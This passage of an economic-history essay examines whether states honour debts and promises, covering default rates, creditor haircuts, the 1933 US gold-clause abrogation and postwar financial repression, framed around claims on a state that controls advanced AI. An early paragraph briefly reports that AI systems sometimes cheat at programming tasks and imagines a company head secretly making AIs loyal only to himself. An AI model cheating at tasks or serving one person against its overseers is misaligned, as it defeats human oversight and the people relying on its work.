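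A more hopeful argument is that the existing order will survive because nobody will be able to replace it. AI companies train their systems to follow written rules, such as serving users and obeying the law. If the training works, the systems will respect existing ownership, and the change may come too fast for anyone to redesign society. A company head who wanted AIs loyal only to himself would have to replace his safety staff with competent accomplices and hide the plan from colleagues, rivals and the government. Realistically, he would also need powerful allies, and people who are already rich would probably want to keep money and property as they are.

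Sceptics reply that today's AI systems do not follow their rules reliably and sometimes cheat at programming tasks. The person who designs an oversight board can also fill it with friends, as Stalin rose by appointing loyalists to key posts. New elites have often used technological change to push out old ones, so the allies might prefer to divide the gains among themselves.

The need for allies seems to be the best reason for hope, but it offers little to people with claims on a state. An AI that obeys the law will also obey a new law that cuts a pension or rewrites a bond. Rich insiders would protect the kinds of property they own, as the merchants did in Stasavage's cities. A state might keep paying its bonds if enough insiders held them, but it probably would not honor a foreign ally's claim.

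The sceptics' argument holds only if the state needs nobody. A state that still buys chips, or the machines that make them, from abroad has suppliers who can make refusal costly, and armed rivals can do the same. A claim's value would then depend on how long the state's dependence lasts, and a government that expected it to end soon might delay payment until it did.

### Where the two views disagree

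A government can have both motives at once, so a case helps to decide between the theories only if they predict different outcomes. They do so in these situations:

| Situation | If states pay to keep their credit | If states pay those who can hurt them |
|---|---|---|
| A government owes both strong and weak creditors | It treats them much alike, because lenders watch how it treats everyone | It pays the strong and offers the weak less |
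| A state does not expect to borrow again | It stops paying | It keeps paying creditors who can still punish it |
| A rich state breaks a promise that it could afford to keep | Its borrowing costs rise | Its borrowing costs barely change unless the losers can retaliate |
| Creditors lose a weapon, such as the use of warships | Payments continue as before | Payments fall |
| Claimants lose their vote or their seats in government | The state pays them as before | The state cuts their claims first |
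| A new regime rejects the old regime's debts | It settles when it wants new loans | It settles when it wants trade, recognition or assets that the creditors' governments control |
| The holder of a claim cannot sell it | The claim fares as well as one that the holder can sell | The claim fares worse |

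## How often states default and how much creditors lose

States that borrow abroad default fairly often, but their creditors usually get part of the money back. Tomz and Wright (2007), in *Do Countries Default in “Bad Times”?*, counted 250 defaults on private foreign lenders by 106 countries since the end of the Napoleonic Wars. They defined a default as starting with a missed payment, a rescheduling on worse terms or an announcement that payments will stop. To calculate how often countries default, they counted only years in which a country had debts. Their sample with data on economic output has 169 defaults in 9,244 country-years of borrowing, or about 1.8 percent a year. Excluding years in which the country was already in default, the rate is about 2.2 percent.

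Countries vary widely around that average. Seventy-five of the 175 states in the sample never defaulted, while Ecuador, Costa Rica, Mexico, Uruguay and Venezuela each defaulted at least eight times. Defaults also come in waves. In the 1980s more than 50 countries, about 40 percent of those that owed money to private foreign creditors, failed to pay in full and on time. Even an investor who had spread money over many countries would have taken many losses at once.

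### What creditors lose

Graf von Luckner and colleagues compiled the longest record of creditor losses, which covers 327 restructurings since 1815. It draws mostly on bonds issued in London up to 1970, and on bank loans and newer bonds after that. They included only exchanges that governments carried out in a crisis and that left creditors with worse terms. They grouped the restructurings into 205 default spells. A spell starts with a missed payment or similar event and ends with a restructuring that holds for at least two years.

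Grouping matters because a first deal often fails. In their cumulative haircut, each loss counts in proportion to the share of the debt that the deal covered:

cumulative haircut = 1 − (1 − s₁H₁) × (1 − s₂H₂) × …

H is the haircut in each deal, and s is the share of the state's debt to foreign private creditors that the deal covered. Suppose a first deal takes 20 percent from half of the debt and a second takes 40 percent from all of it. Creditors keep 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the original value, a loss of 46 percent, although the two haircuts average 30 percent. Brazil's deals between 1983 and 1994 had haircuts ranging from −9 percent (creditors gained slightly) to 29 percent, and the cumulative loss was 46.6 percent.

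On this measure the average loss has barely changed in two centuries. It was 46 percent for bonds up to 1970, 47 percent for bank loans from 1970 to 1997 and 47 percent for bonds since. The average is a poor guide to any single case, because creditors lost 17 percent or less in a quarter of the spells and 79 percent or more in another quarter.

Only ten restructurings, about 3 percent, cost creditors everything. Nine of the ten followed a revolution, foreign intervention, an annexation or the break-up of an empire. The tenth was in the Dominican Republic in 1872, when parliament declared the debts illegitimate. Haircuts averaged about 60 percent in defaults that overlapped with wars, revolutions or break-ups, and about 40 percent in the others. Some of that gap reflects long defaults and heavy debts. When Graf von Luckner and colleagues put all their explanatory factors into one regression,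 the extra loss linked to revolutions fell from 19 percentage points to 6.5, and the extra loss linked to the two world wars was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Each additional year in default was associated with a further loss of 2.5 points.

Graf von Luckner and colleagues argue that the rarity of total loss supports Bulow and Rogoff, who expected debtors and creditors to keep renegotiating, and counts against models like Eaton and Gersovitz's, in which a defaulter pays nothing. This is a fair criticism of the models but weaker evidence against the reputation theory itself, because a government also has a reason to pay part of what it owes if lenders punish large haircuts more than small ones.

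### Debts missing from the record

The haircut data leave out debts to a state's own citizens. In *This Time Is Different* (2009), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff found that domestic debt crises were far less well documented than external ones. They also argued that domestic debt helps to predict external default, since governments repay both from the same tax revenue. A state that defaulted on its own citizens can look like a reliable debtor because historians have looked mainly at its foreign bonds.

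The *BoC–BoE Sovereign Default Database*, maintained by the Bank of Canada with the Bank of England, has broader coverage. It estimates the stock of government debt in default, including loans from other governments. For the 2024 edition, Beers, Ndukwe and Charron (2024) re-examined defaults on local-currency debt. According to the Bank of Canada's *Staff research* page, the 2025 edition shows a fall in the dollar value of debt in default and adds data on unpaid official loans from China. These figures measure how much debt is in default, not how much creditors eventually lose.

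### Defaults in good times

Defaults are less concentrated in recessions than they would be if states defaulted only when they could not pay. Tomz and Wright compared each country's output with its long-run trend and found that 61.5 percent of defaults began when output was below trend. A standard model descended from Eaton and Gersovitz's predicted about 86 percent. The risk was higher in very bad years. When output was more than 7 percent below trend, 4.3 percent of borrowers began a default that year, compared with 2.3 percent when output was more than 7 percent above trend. Tomz and Wright suggest that many of the defaults that began above trend followed political upheavals that brought to power people who wanted to default.

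The share of defaults that happen in good times depends heavily on how one estimates the trend in output. The usual method, the Hodrick–Prescott filter, fits a smooth line through the whole series, including the years after the default. A slump that follows a default pulls the line down, so the year of default can look normal. Argentina's output shrank by 5 percent in 2001, yet one version of the filter puts it 0.2 percent above trend that year. In *Do countries default in bad times?*, Panizza (2025) used a method that forecasts each year's output from earlier data only, which puts Argentina 7.3 percent below trend. He applied both methods to 79 defaults between 1975 and 2020. The filter classed 35 to 44 percent of them as defaults in good times, depending on its settings, while the forecasting method classed only 19 percent (15 cases) that way.

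Panizza's figure seems the better one for recent decades, though it doesn't resolve what happened in the nineteenth century. Even 19 percent is not the share of defaults in which a state could pay but refused, because about a third of his 15 cases had special circumstances, such as South Africa's default under sanctions in 1985 and Slovenia's in 1992, just after independence. He singles out Ecuador's 2008 default as purely political. The country's output was nearly 4 percent above trend, and President Rafael Correa had promised in his campaign not to pay.

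A government can be short of money even when output is high. Chile defaulted in 1880 with output more than 10 percent above trend, but it was also fighting a war against Peru and Bolivia. Conversely, a government in a mild recession may be able to pay and use the recession as an excuse not to. The evidence suggests that clear refusals to pay are a small minority of recorded defaults.

### The expected loss on a long claim

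A state with a 1 percent chance of defaulting each year has about a 26 percent chance of defaulting at least once in 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰). If a default costs the holder of a 30-year claim 45 percent of its value, the expected loss is about 12 percent (0.26 × 0.45). If the holder loses everything, the expected loss is about 26 percent. Bondholders rarely lose everything, but a total loss may be the more realistic assumption for a treaty payment or a promised share of AI profits, which a government could stop paying.

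The next table repeats the calculation with rates from Tomz and Wright's data. They classed a country as rich if its income per person was at least half that of the United States. Subtracting the other countries from their totals leaves 6 defaults in 2,606 country-years for countries that were rich in 2000, and 18 in 2,178 for those rich in 1913.

| Group | Yearly chance of default | Expected loss over 30 years if default takes 45 percent | Expected loss if default takes everything |
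|---|---|---|---|
| Countries rich in 2000 | 0.23 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent |
| Countries rich in 1913 | 0.83 percent | 10 percent | 22 percent |
| Round-number example | 1 percent | 12 percent | 26 percent |
| All borrowers | 1.83 percent | 19 percent | 43 percent |

The lowest rate relies on hindsight, because its list of rich countries dates from 2000 and leaves out those that defaulted and then fell behind. The 1913 list is closer to what a creditor could have known. It probably includes countries such as Argentina, which were rich then and defaulted after falling behind. The 1913 rate is a better guide to the risk of holding a claim on a state that has only recently become rich. All four rows are calculated as if the risk were the same every year, but defaults come in waves.

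Bondholders earn higher returns for taking this risk. *Sovereign Bonds Since Waterloo* (Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch 2022) covers 266,000 monthly prices of foreign-currency government bonds traded in London and New York from 1815 to 2016. After inflation, and including defaults and major wars, the bonds returned more than 6 percent a year on average, about 3 to 4 points above safer government bonds. A 1.8 percent yearly chance of losing 45 percent amounts to an average loss of about 0.8 points a year, so lenders as a group have done well from lending to risky states. A pensioner or an ally cannot charge a higher rate to cover the risk of not being paid, so the same chance of default is worse for them.

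### Great powers

Probably none of these rates applies to a very powerful state. Graf von Luckner and colleagues had income figures for 277 of their restructurings, and no debtor in those cases ranked above the 86th percentile of world income. The United States, Britain and France are not among their defaulters. All three have broken promises, but in ways that the haircut data don't cover.

| Type of breach | State | What happened | In the haircut data? | Section |
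|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repudiation | Russia, 1917 | The revolutionary government cancelled the old regime's foreign debts | Yes, 100 percent | The Bolshevik repudiation and what its bondholders recovered |
| Repudiation | China, after 1949 | The Communist government rejected earlier foreign debts | Yes, 100 percent | Whether a new regime owes the old regime's debts |
| Default | Ottoman Empire, from 1915 | Payments stopped during the First World War, and the empire then broke up | Yes, 100 percent | Whether a new regime owes the old regime's debts |
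| Default | Germany, 1930s | The government stopped paying many foreign bondholders | Yes | War debts and foreign bonds in the 1930s |
| Default | Britain and France, 1930s | Both stopped repaying war loans from the United States | No, the creditor was a government | War debts and foreign bonds in the 1930s |
| Abrogation | United States, 1933 | Congress cancelled promises to pay in gold | No | The United States' abrogation of gold clauses, 1933 to 1935 |
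| Inflation | Germany, early 1920s | Hyperinflation wiped out debts in marks | No | Inflation and capped interest rates as partial default |
| Inflation | United States and Britain, after 1945 | Prices rose while governments held interest rates down | No | Inflation and capped interest rates as partial default |
| Amendment of a statute | United States, 1983 | Congress raised the age for a full Social Security pension | No | Social Security and other promises a legislature can change |
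| Late payment | United States, 1979 | Administrative delays held up some Treasury payments | No | Claims on states and the ways states avoid paying them |

The haircut data include Russia, China and the Ottoman Empire, each of which had gone through a revolution or a collapse. The intact powers are mostly in the rows marked "No". Germany in the 1930s does not fit this pattern, because its government was firmly in control and rearming while foreign bondholders went unpaid.

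The haircut data record no defaults by the United States, Britain or France since 1815, a total of about 600 country-years. If we count the gold clauses, the two unpaid war debts and the two postwar inflations, which those data exclude, there are five breaches, or about 0.8 percent a year. Without the inflations, which many people would not call breaches, there are three, or 0.5 percent. Neither figure is a proper estimate, because the table lists prominent cases and would miss smaller ones. Each breach also fell on one class of creditor, so the risk to a particular claim was lower than the risk that the state would break some promise.

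A fair comparison group would be drawn from a list of great powers made before anyone knew how they would behave. For each type of claim, it would cover every year in which one of them owed money and could pay, including the many years in which it paid. It would also separate foreign creditors from citizens, and private lenders from governments, because the two theories predict different treatment for them.

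The most useful evidence about a state that controls AI would come from the years just after a country's wealth or power jumped. Britain during its industrial rise and the United States after 1945 are candidates, and perhaps the oil exporters of the 1970s. There are too few of these episodes to estimate reliably how often states breach in them. Even ten episodes without a breach would not rule out a high risk. If the true chance of a breach were one in four per episode, ten in a row without one would still occur about 6 percent of the time.

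## The United States' abrogation of gold clauses, 1933 to 1935

Before 1933 almost every long-term bond sold in the United States carried a gold clause, a promise to pay in gold coin of a fixed weight. Lenders wanted the clause because a government can make paper money worth less. In June 1933 Congress cancelled gold clauses in all contracts, including the government's own bonds, and less than eight months later President Franklin Roosevelt cut the dollar's gold value by 41 percent. The United States was one of the world's two financial centers. The Treasury was also borrowing heavily, so a loss of credit would have hurt it at once.

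### From gold surrender to devaluation

On 5 April 1933, a month after taking office, Roosevelt ordered people and businesses to sell their gold to the government within three weeks at the official price of $20.67 an ounce. Two weeks later he banned most gold exports, and the dollar fell 9.8 percent against the pound in a day. He told reporters that "the whole problem before us is to raise commodity prices", chiefly to help farmers (Edwards, Longstaff and Garcia Marin, 2015, *The U.S. Debt Restructuring of 1933*). In May Congress gave him the power to raise the official gold price to as much as $41.34, which would have halved the gold in a dollar.

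Devaluing the dollar would not have helped a borrower with a gold clause, because he would have owed more dollars. Congress therefore passed the Joint Resolution of 5 June 1933, which declared gold clauses contrary to public policy and allowed debtors to settle every debt, old or new, dollar for dollar in any legal tender. The government then bought newly mined gold at rising prices, from $29.01 an ounce in October to $34.06 at the end of December, and on 31 January 1934 Roosevelt fixed the price at $35. This reduced the gold dollar from 25.8 grains of metal to about 15.24, so a debt of one old gold dollar was now worth 25.8 ÷ 15.24 ≈ 1.69 new dollars.

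On 2 May 1933, four weeks after the order to surrender gold, the Treasury still issued more than $550 million of notes payable in gold coin, as Justice James McReynolds noted in his dissent for four members of the Supreme Court in the *Gold Clause Cases*.

The administration estimated that $120 billion of debt carried gold clauses, $100 billion of it private and $20 billion public, when national income was slightly above $66 billion. In the *Oral Argument of the Attorney General* before the U.S. Supreme Court, Homer Cummings said that the country had $4 billion in gold and the world $11 billion. Debtors could not have paid all these debts in coin, but they could have paid enough paper dollars to match the gold value, which the bondholders were willing to accept.

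Honoring the gold clauses would have been expensive for the Treasury but possible. It owed about $21 billion on bonds with these clauses, so the extra 69 percent would have come to about $14.5 billion, spread over the years until the bonds matured. The annual interest of $700 million would have risen by about $485 million. But the devaluation gave the Treasury a book profit of $2.8 billion on its gold, enough to cover nearly six years of the extra interest. The government seems to have chosen not to pay the extra amount, although it did so during a depression that had cut national income by about half.

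### Railroad bonds and gold certificates

Creditors sued, and on 18 February 1935 the Supreme Court decided four cases, each by five votes to four. In *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co.*, it upheld the cancellation of the gold clause in a private railroad bond. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes reasoned that people cannot put a matter beyond the reach of Congress by making a contract about it. He cited an earlier case about a railroad that in 1871 had promised free travel in return for the release of a claim for damages. The Court had refused to enforce that promise after Congress passed a new railroad law in 1906.

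Hughes still had to show that gold clauses interfered with the government's monetary policy, and he pointed to the debtors' income. Railroads collected fares and cities collected taxes in devalued dollars, and they could hardly pay $1.69 for each dollar of debt when their receipts had not risen to match. The government's lawyers warned of widespread bankruptcy.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Nortz v. United States* (1935) concerned gold certificates, paper money that the Treasury had issued against deposits of gold coin. Nortz handed in certificates for $106,300 on 17 January 1934, two weeks before the devaluation, and received the same sum in ordinary notes. He claimed another $64,334.07 on the grounds that gold was already worth at least $33.43 an ounce. The Court held that he had lost nothing, because if the Treasury had given him coin, the law would have required him to surrender it for the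 same $106,300.

His lawyers had attacked this argument in advance. During the First World War the government had taken the whole output of many factories, and the lawyers asked whether it could have paid whatever it liked because the factories had no other lawful buyer. The comparison seems a good one, since in both cases the government set the price and forbade anyone to sell elsewhere.

A state could apply the same reasoning to any promise to deliver something whose use it controls. If it promised foreigners a fixed quantity of computing power and then restricted who could use it, its courts might value the promise at what the computing power was worth under those restrictions.

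### Perry's Liberty bond

John Perry owned a $10,000 Liberty bond, which the government had sold to the public to pay for the First World War. It promised payment in "gold coin of the present standard of value". The Treasury called the bond for repayment in April 1934 and offered him $10,000 in paper money. He asked for $16,931.25.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Perry v. United States* (1935), Chief Justice Hughes treated the government's promise to pay in gold differently from the railroad's. The Constitution lets Congress borrow "on the credit of the United States", and he reasoned that Congress could not pledge that credit and then use its power over money to withdraw the pledge. If Congress could change the kind of money due, it could also change the amount, and the pledge would be worthless. He also cited the Fourteenth Amendment, which says that the validity of the public debt shall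 not be questioned. He concluded that the Joint Resolution was unconstitutional as applied to the government's own bonds.

Perry nevertheless received nothing more. Hughes held that a creditor who sues for breach of contract can recover only his actual loss, which in this case depended on what the promised coin would have been worth to Perry for legal uses. Perry could not export gold or sell it on a free market, so he could only have used the coin as ordinary money, and a gold dollar bought no more than a paper one. Hughes concluded that paying him $16,931.25 would be "an unjustified enrichment".

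The Supreme Court ruled five to four in Perry v. United States that the government owed Perry nothing. However, eight of the nine justices found that Congress had exceeded its power. These were Hughes, the three justices who joined his opinion, and the four dissenters. Harlan Stone agreed that Perry should get nothing but declined to rule on whether Congress had exceeded its power.

### Did Perry lose anything?

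The government argued that Perry was better off than when the bond was issued, because prices had fallen. According to its lawyers, the $16,931 he claimed would have bought 2.87 times as much in 1934 as $10,000 did in 1918, and about twice as much as $10,000 did from 1921 to 1929. By those figures, the $10,000 he was offered would have bought about 1.7 times as much as it did in 1918, and about 1.2 times as much as it did from 1921 to 1929.

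| Dollars received in 1934 | Buying power compared with $10,000 in 1918 | Buying power compared with $10,000 in 1921–1929 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (offered) | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| $16,931 (claimed) | 2.87 times | 2 times |

The 1918 comparison seems to rest on wholesale prices, which usually swing more than the prices households pay, so the gain in buying power was probably smaller than it suggests. But a person who lent $10,000 in 1918 still got back more buying power than he had lent, even without the gold.

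Falling prices benefited everyone who had lent dollars, including lenders without a gold clause. The clause was supposed to give its holder more than other lenders received if the government devalued, but after the devaluation he received the same as they did. Perry lost 41 percent of what the contract promised him (1 − 10,000/16,931). McReynolds pointed out that the clause would have benefited the borrower if gold had fallen in value.

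The domestic test is also a poor measure of foreigners' losses. A French holder of the same bond would have converted his dollars into francs, which were still tied to gold, and received 41 percent fewer francs than the gold would have brought him. Most holders of Treasury debt were American, but McReynolds noted that people in many parts of the world owned these bonds.

Stone found another gap in the reasoning. Perry did not need coin, because the government could have paid him 16,931.25 paper dollars, which he could legally have held and spent. Only the Joint Resolution prevented that payment, and Hughes had just declared it invalid for government bonds. Stone concluded that the Court was in fact upholding the resolution, and he saw no point in assuring Perry of an inviolable right while denying him any remedy. McReynolds drew the opposite conclusion from the same gap. He argued that the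 government had itself made payment in gold impossible, so it could not cite that impossibility as the reason nobody had lost anything. He wrote that default was "thus made both easy and safe!"

Stone and McReynolds seem to have the stronger argument. If the right was valid, the loss was easy to calculate, and the Court's test let the debtor use legislation to decide how much its breach had cost the creditor.

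### Closing the courts

Under the ruling, bondholders might still recover if they could prove a loss, which would have been easier if prices had risen or if they lived abroad. Stone had remarked that the government could remove this problem by withdrawing its consent to be sued. In August 1935 Congress withdrew that consent for gold-clause claims on the government, allowing only a few months for new suits. Hughes's opinion permitted this, since he had written that Congress has no duty to provide a remedy in court and that a promise without one still binds "the conscience of the sovereign".

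The U.S. Supreme Court heard at least one later group of gold-clause cases, over interest coupons on gold-clause bonds that the Treasury had called early, and again sided with the government. This contradicts Edwards and colleagues, who write that the Court refused to hear any later gold-clause suit.

*Perry* probably mattered more as a statement about contracts than as protection for bondholders. Hughes relied on *Lynch v. United States* (1934), which held that Congress could cut gratuities to save money but could not cancel insurance policies it had sold to servicemen. That distinction favors anyone who holds a contract but does little for people whose payments rest only on a statute, such as the pensioner who lost in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960).

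### What investors did

Edwards and colleagues looked for signs that lenders punished the Treasury, beginning with 62 auctions of new debt between 1930 and 1936. The Treasury never came close to lacking buyers, who applied for 5.23 times the amount on offer before the abrogation and 5.93 times afterwards. But the mix of securities had changed by then, with many more long-term bonds. After adjusting for each issue's type, size, interest rate and any right to exchange old securities for it, Edwards and colleagues estimated that the ratio was 1.85 lower after the abrogation. This estimate is too imprecise to tell us much, since the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 7 to a rise of about 3.

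They also examined 40 occasions on which holders of old Treasury securities could exchange them for new ones. After the abrogation, holders exchanged about 80 percent of their gold-clause securities for new ones without the clause. Holders exchanged 91 percent of the $1.9 billion of Liberty bonds that the Treasury called in October 1933. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that the loss of the gold clause lowered the share exchanged by about 7 percentage points, from 89 percent to 82 percent.

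Accepting the exchange looks like forgiveness, though holders may only have lacked alternatives. Those who refused got paper dollars rather than gold, so refusing could not undo their loss. The new bonds were also offered at face value, which was attractive whenever they traded for more. The 7 points are probably a better sign of resentment, and they are fairly small.

To study borrowing costs, Edwards and colleagues compared daily yields on five Treasury bonds issued with gold clauses and five issued later without them, weighting the groups so that they had the same average time to payment. The gap is the extra yield on the bonds without the clause, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

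| Period | What had happened | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| August 1933 to January 1934 | Clause cancelled, gold still officially $20.67 | 0 |
| February to December 1934 | Dollar devalued | 4.8 |
| January to mid-February 1935 | Supreme Court hearing the cases | 8.8 |
| Mid-February to May 1935 | Government had won | 8.4 |

By February 1935 the Treasury had issued about $16.5 billion of debt without gold clauses. A gap of 8 basis points on that sum is about $13 million a year, whereas paying the interest on the old debt at its gold value would have cost $485 million a year.

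This gap measures the value that buyers put on a small chance of being paid in gold after all. It does not measure lost trust in the Treasury, which owed both groups of bonds, because a loss of trust would have raised both yields and left the gap unchanged. The payments on these bonds were about nine years away on average, so a gap of 8.8 basis points made the gold-clause bonds worth roughly 0.8 percent more. Full payment at gold value would have made them worth 69 percent more. Ignoring risk, the implied chance of full payment was only about 1 percent, even while the Court was hearing the case.

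Investors may have thought the government would win, or would find another way out if it lost. According to a February 1935 newspaper report in the archive Papers Past, the administration had bills ready to rush through Congress after an adverse ruling and was prepared to close the securities exchanges. The gap hardly narrowed after the government won, which puzzled Edwards and colleagues. They suggest investors hoped for a return to gold once the economy recovered.

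The level of Treasury yields is better evidence about trust, and it barely moved around June 1933. However, Edwards and colleagues found what they call a flight to quality. Before the abrogation, British, French and Swiss government bonds, payable in dollars and listed in New York, yielded 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points more than matching Treasury bonds. Between the abrogation and the devaluation, they yielded about 2 points less.

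A flight from Treasury bonds should have raised their yields, though, and yields did not rise. Some of the foreign bonds had negative yields, so a buyer who expected only the promised number of dollars would have done better to hold cash. Buyers may have expected payment in gold value. France and Switzerland were still on the gold standard, and the House of Lords, Britain's highest court, sided with the creditor on gold clauses at about this time. Edwards and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, noting that prices rose by more than the devaluation could explain. Still, it seems at least as plausible as a loss of faith in the Treasury.

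Randall Kroszner (1999), in *Is It Better to Forgive than to Receive?*, found that both share prices and corporate bond prices rose in the two days around the ruling. Corporate bondholders apparently gained from losing their gold claims, presumably because a company that owed less was less likely to go bankrupt. Lower bankruptcy risk cannot explain the Treasury's easy borrowing, since few people can have expected the Treasury to go bankrupt.

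Edwards and colleagues lean towards the idea of an excusable default, which lenders do not punish because they can see that circumstances forced it. More than a dozen governments had defaulted between 1930 and 1932, and other countries had already devalued. They also wonder whether some bondholders did not notice the loss because they were still paid the full number of dollars. Another reason may be that the new bonds did not promise gold, so the government could not break that promise to their buyers.

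The episode counts against any simple version of the reputation theory, in which a rich state that breaks its word pays more for its next loan. Whether it supports the sanctions theory is less clear. American bondholders were voters, and many were presumably banks and wealthy families, yet they lost to a much larger group of indebted farmers and companies. We also cannot tell from one episode whether lenders would have been as forgiving if the government had abrogated the clauses in a boom, when nobody could have called it an emergency.

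### Was it a default?

In 2011 the White House press secretary, Jay Carney, said that the United States had never defaulted on its debt, but Reinhart and Rogoff include 1933 in their list of sovereign defaults. The disagreement goes back to the gold clause lawsuits, in which the government's lawyers described the cancellation of the clauses as "regulation rather than repudiation".

The abrogation's defenders had some good arguments. The Treasury paid the full number of dollars on time, and those dollars bought more than the ones it had borrowed. Congress treated the government's creditors like everyone else who was owed dollars, and it did not single out foreign lenders. Cummings also quoted a court in The Hague, which had found that Congress acted from urgent necessity and not to injure creditors.

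The bonds specified the weight of the gold, and the Treasury sold them on that promise. Justice Stone voted for the government but still called its action a repudiation of its undertaking. Justice McReynolds quoted the senator who proposed the power to devalue as saying that it might transfer almost $200 billion from one class to another, first from people with bank deposits and then from people who owned bonds. At least that senator, then, intended to shift wealth away from creditors.

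If default means failing to pay a debt on the terms promised, the abrogation was a default, even though there were good reasons for it. It hurt most creditors much less than a 41 percent haircut usually does, because falling prices had already made up for the loss. The Treasury did not dispute the rest of the debt, so "abrogation" describes the act better than "repudiation."

### The creditors who were compensated

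Congress compensated some of those who lost from the devaluation. In May 1934 it provided $7.4 million for American officials abroad, whose dollar salaries now bought less foreign money. In June it authorized a credit of $23,862,750.78 to the government of the Philippines, then an American possession, which kept its currency reserves in banks in the United States. The credit equaled the rise in the dollar value of the gold those reserves had been worth before the devaluation, less interest. McReynolds cited it as proof that the government could calculate such losses exactly when it wanted to. He described the money as already appropriated, though the law only authorized payment once funds became available.

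Panama had a stronger claim. Under the canal treaty of 1903, the United States owed it $250,000 a year in gold coin. After the devaluation, the United States offered the same number of new dollars, and Panama refused them. The two governments settled the dispute in a 1936 treaty, which the U.S. Senate did not approve until 1939. The treaty raised the annuity to 430,000 balboas, equal to $430,000. Matching the old gold value would have taken about $423,000 (250,000 × 1.693), so Panama got slightly more than full compensation.

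Panama had no army or market with which to threaten the United States, and it could not sell its claim to Americans. But the canal ran through its territory, and the United States wanted its cooperation. Congress could not rewrite a treaty promise as it could a domestic bond without provoking a dispute with Panama. Paying also cost only about $180,000 more a year and gave American bondholders no right they could use in court. The annuity was one item in a wider renegotiation, so it is hard to say how much of the increase Panama won by insisting on gold and how much the United States conceded for other reasons.

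## Inflation and capped interest rates as partial default

Congress had to pass a law to cancel the gold clauses, and bondholders could challenge it in court. A government that owes only its own paper money can reduce the real value of its debt through inflation, without changing the contract. It makes every payment on time, in money that buys less. After 1945 the United States and Britain shrank enormous war debts partly in this way.

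### Two ways to shrink a debt

One way is inflation that lenders did not expect. Suppose investors want to earn 2 percent a year after inflation and expect prices to rise by 0.5 percent a year, so they buy a ten-year government bond that pays 2.5 percent. If inflation then runs at 5.5 percent, each dollar they lent, with interest reinvested at the same rate, ends up with the buying power of

(1.025 ÷ 1.055)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75 dollars

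The investors expected to gain about 22 percent in buying power but have lost 25 percent. They are 38 percent worse off than they expected, which is not far from the average haircut of about 45 percent.

The state gains this much only because it fixed the interest rate for ten years. If it had borrowed for one year at a time, lenders would have demanded a higher rate after the first year and lost about 5 percent.

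The other way is financial repression, which can work even when everyone expects the inflation. The government holds down the interest rate on its debt, either by having the central bank buy bonds or by capping the interest banks pay depositors. To keep savers from moving their money elsewhere, it restricts investment abroad through capital controls and bans owning gold. Other rules make banks and pension funds hold government bonds.

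*The Liquidation of Government Debt* (Reinhart and Sbrancia, 2014) separates what a state gains from inflation from what it gains by capping interest rates. Suppose a state owes 100 for a year at a capped rate of 2.5 percent, when lenders in a free market would have received 5 percent. Everyone expects inflation of 3 percent, but it turns out to be 5.5 percent.

Gain from repression = 100 × (0.05 − 0.025) ÷ 1.03 ≈ 2.4

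Gain from surprise = 100 × (1.025 ÷ 1.03) × (0.055 − 0.03) ÷ 1.055 ≈ 2.4

At the end of the year, the lenders have 97.2 in buying power instead of 101.9. With better forecasting they would have seen the surprise coming, but they still would not have got a higher rate.

### The wartime cap on US yields

In April 1942, at the Treasury's request, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) capped the yields on government debt, from 0.375 percent on Treasury bills to 2.5 percent on long-term bonds. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, so the Fed enforced the caps by buying as many bonds as it took to hold prices up. According to the Chicago Fed, the caps were slightly above the yields of November 1941, just before the United States entered the war, so lenders did not give up much at the start.

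Bondholders' losses came after the war. Price controls had contained inflation until June 1946. Over the next five fiscal years, consumer prices rose by an average of 7.1 percent a year, and by 18.3 percent in the worst year. The Fed could not raise interest rates much in response because it had committed to buying long-term bonds at the capped yield.

President Harry Truman wanted to keep the cap on interest rates during the Korean War, but inflation was above 8 percent and the Fed resisted, as Brookings' *What is the Treasury-Fed Accord of 1951, and why is it important?* recounts. In March 1951 the Treasury and the Fed agreed to end the cap. The White House then forced out the Fed's chairman and replaced him with William McChesney Martin, who had negotiated for the Treasury. According to Federal Reserve History's *From WWII to the Treasury-Fed Accord*, Martin unexpectedly put price stability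 first.

While still at the Treasury, Martin defended an offer to exchange marketable 2.5 percent bonds for nonmarketable 29.5-year bonds paying 2.75 percent. He told Fed officials that people who thought it a "trick issue" were right, because its purpose was to "lock up" long-term debt. Owners who accepted got a slightly higher rate but could not sell the new bonds if inflation rose.

### What the United States and Britain saved

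Reinhart and Sbrancia studied 12 countries from 1945 to 1980. Interest on government debt was lower than inflation in about half of those years in the United States and roughly 60 percent in Britain. American debt returned an average of −0.3 percent a year after inflation, and British debt −1.7 percent. At the British average, a saver who reinvested all the interest for 36 years would have kept about 54 percent of the original buying power.

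In years when returns were negative, the two governments reduced their debts by an average of 2 to 3.5 percent of GDP (annual national output) a year. An earlier version of the paper, from 2011, put the figure at 3 to 4 percent. Reinhart and Sbrancia also estimated the total saving on interest, including years when returns were positive but low, at 1 to 2.1 percent of GDP a year for the United States. That range assumes that lenders in a free market would have earned 1 to 3 percent after inflation, a rate nobody could observe while the controls lasted.

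Britain's earlier history suggests that these savings mattered. After the Napoleonic Wars, its debt took more than 40 years to fall from about 260 percent of GDP to about 100 percent, in an era of stable prices and free capital movement. After the Second World War, the debt fell by a comparable amount in 20 years, although the economy grew at about the same rate in both periods.

Many economists credit growth for the fall in US debt from 106 percent of GDP in 1946 to 23 percent in 1974. Acalin and Ball (2023) tested this in *Did the U.S. Really Grow Out of Its World War II Debt?* by recalculating the debt without primary surpluses (the amount by which taxes exceed spending before interest) and without the low real interest rates caused by the yield cap and surprise inflation. They worked out when the Treasury had issued the debt outstanding in each year, and used surveys to estimate what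 inflation lenders had expected when it was issued. For debt issued under the cap, they substituted the average real rates of the following decade.

| Scenario | Debt in 1974 (percent of GDP) | Debt in 2022 (percent of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 23 | 97 |
| Primary budget always balanced | 40 | 53 |
| No yield cap or surprise inflation | 51 | 123 |
| Both changes | 74 | 84 |

Growth in excess of undistorted interest rates accounts for only 32 of the 83 points by which the debt fell. Low real rates, which reduced the debt at lenders' expense, account for 28 points, surpluses for 17, and the interaction between them for 6. These results weaken the hope that fast growth alone makes old promises easy to keep.

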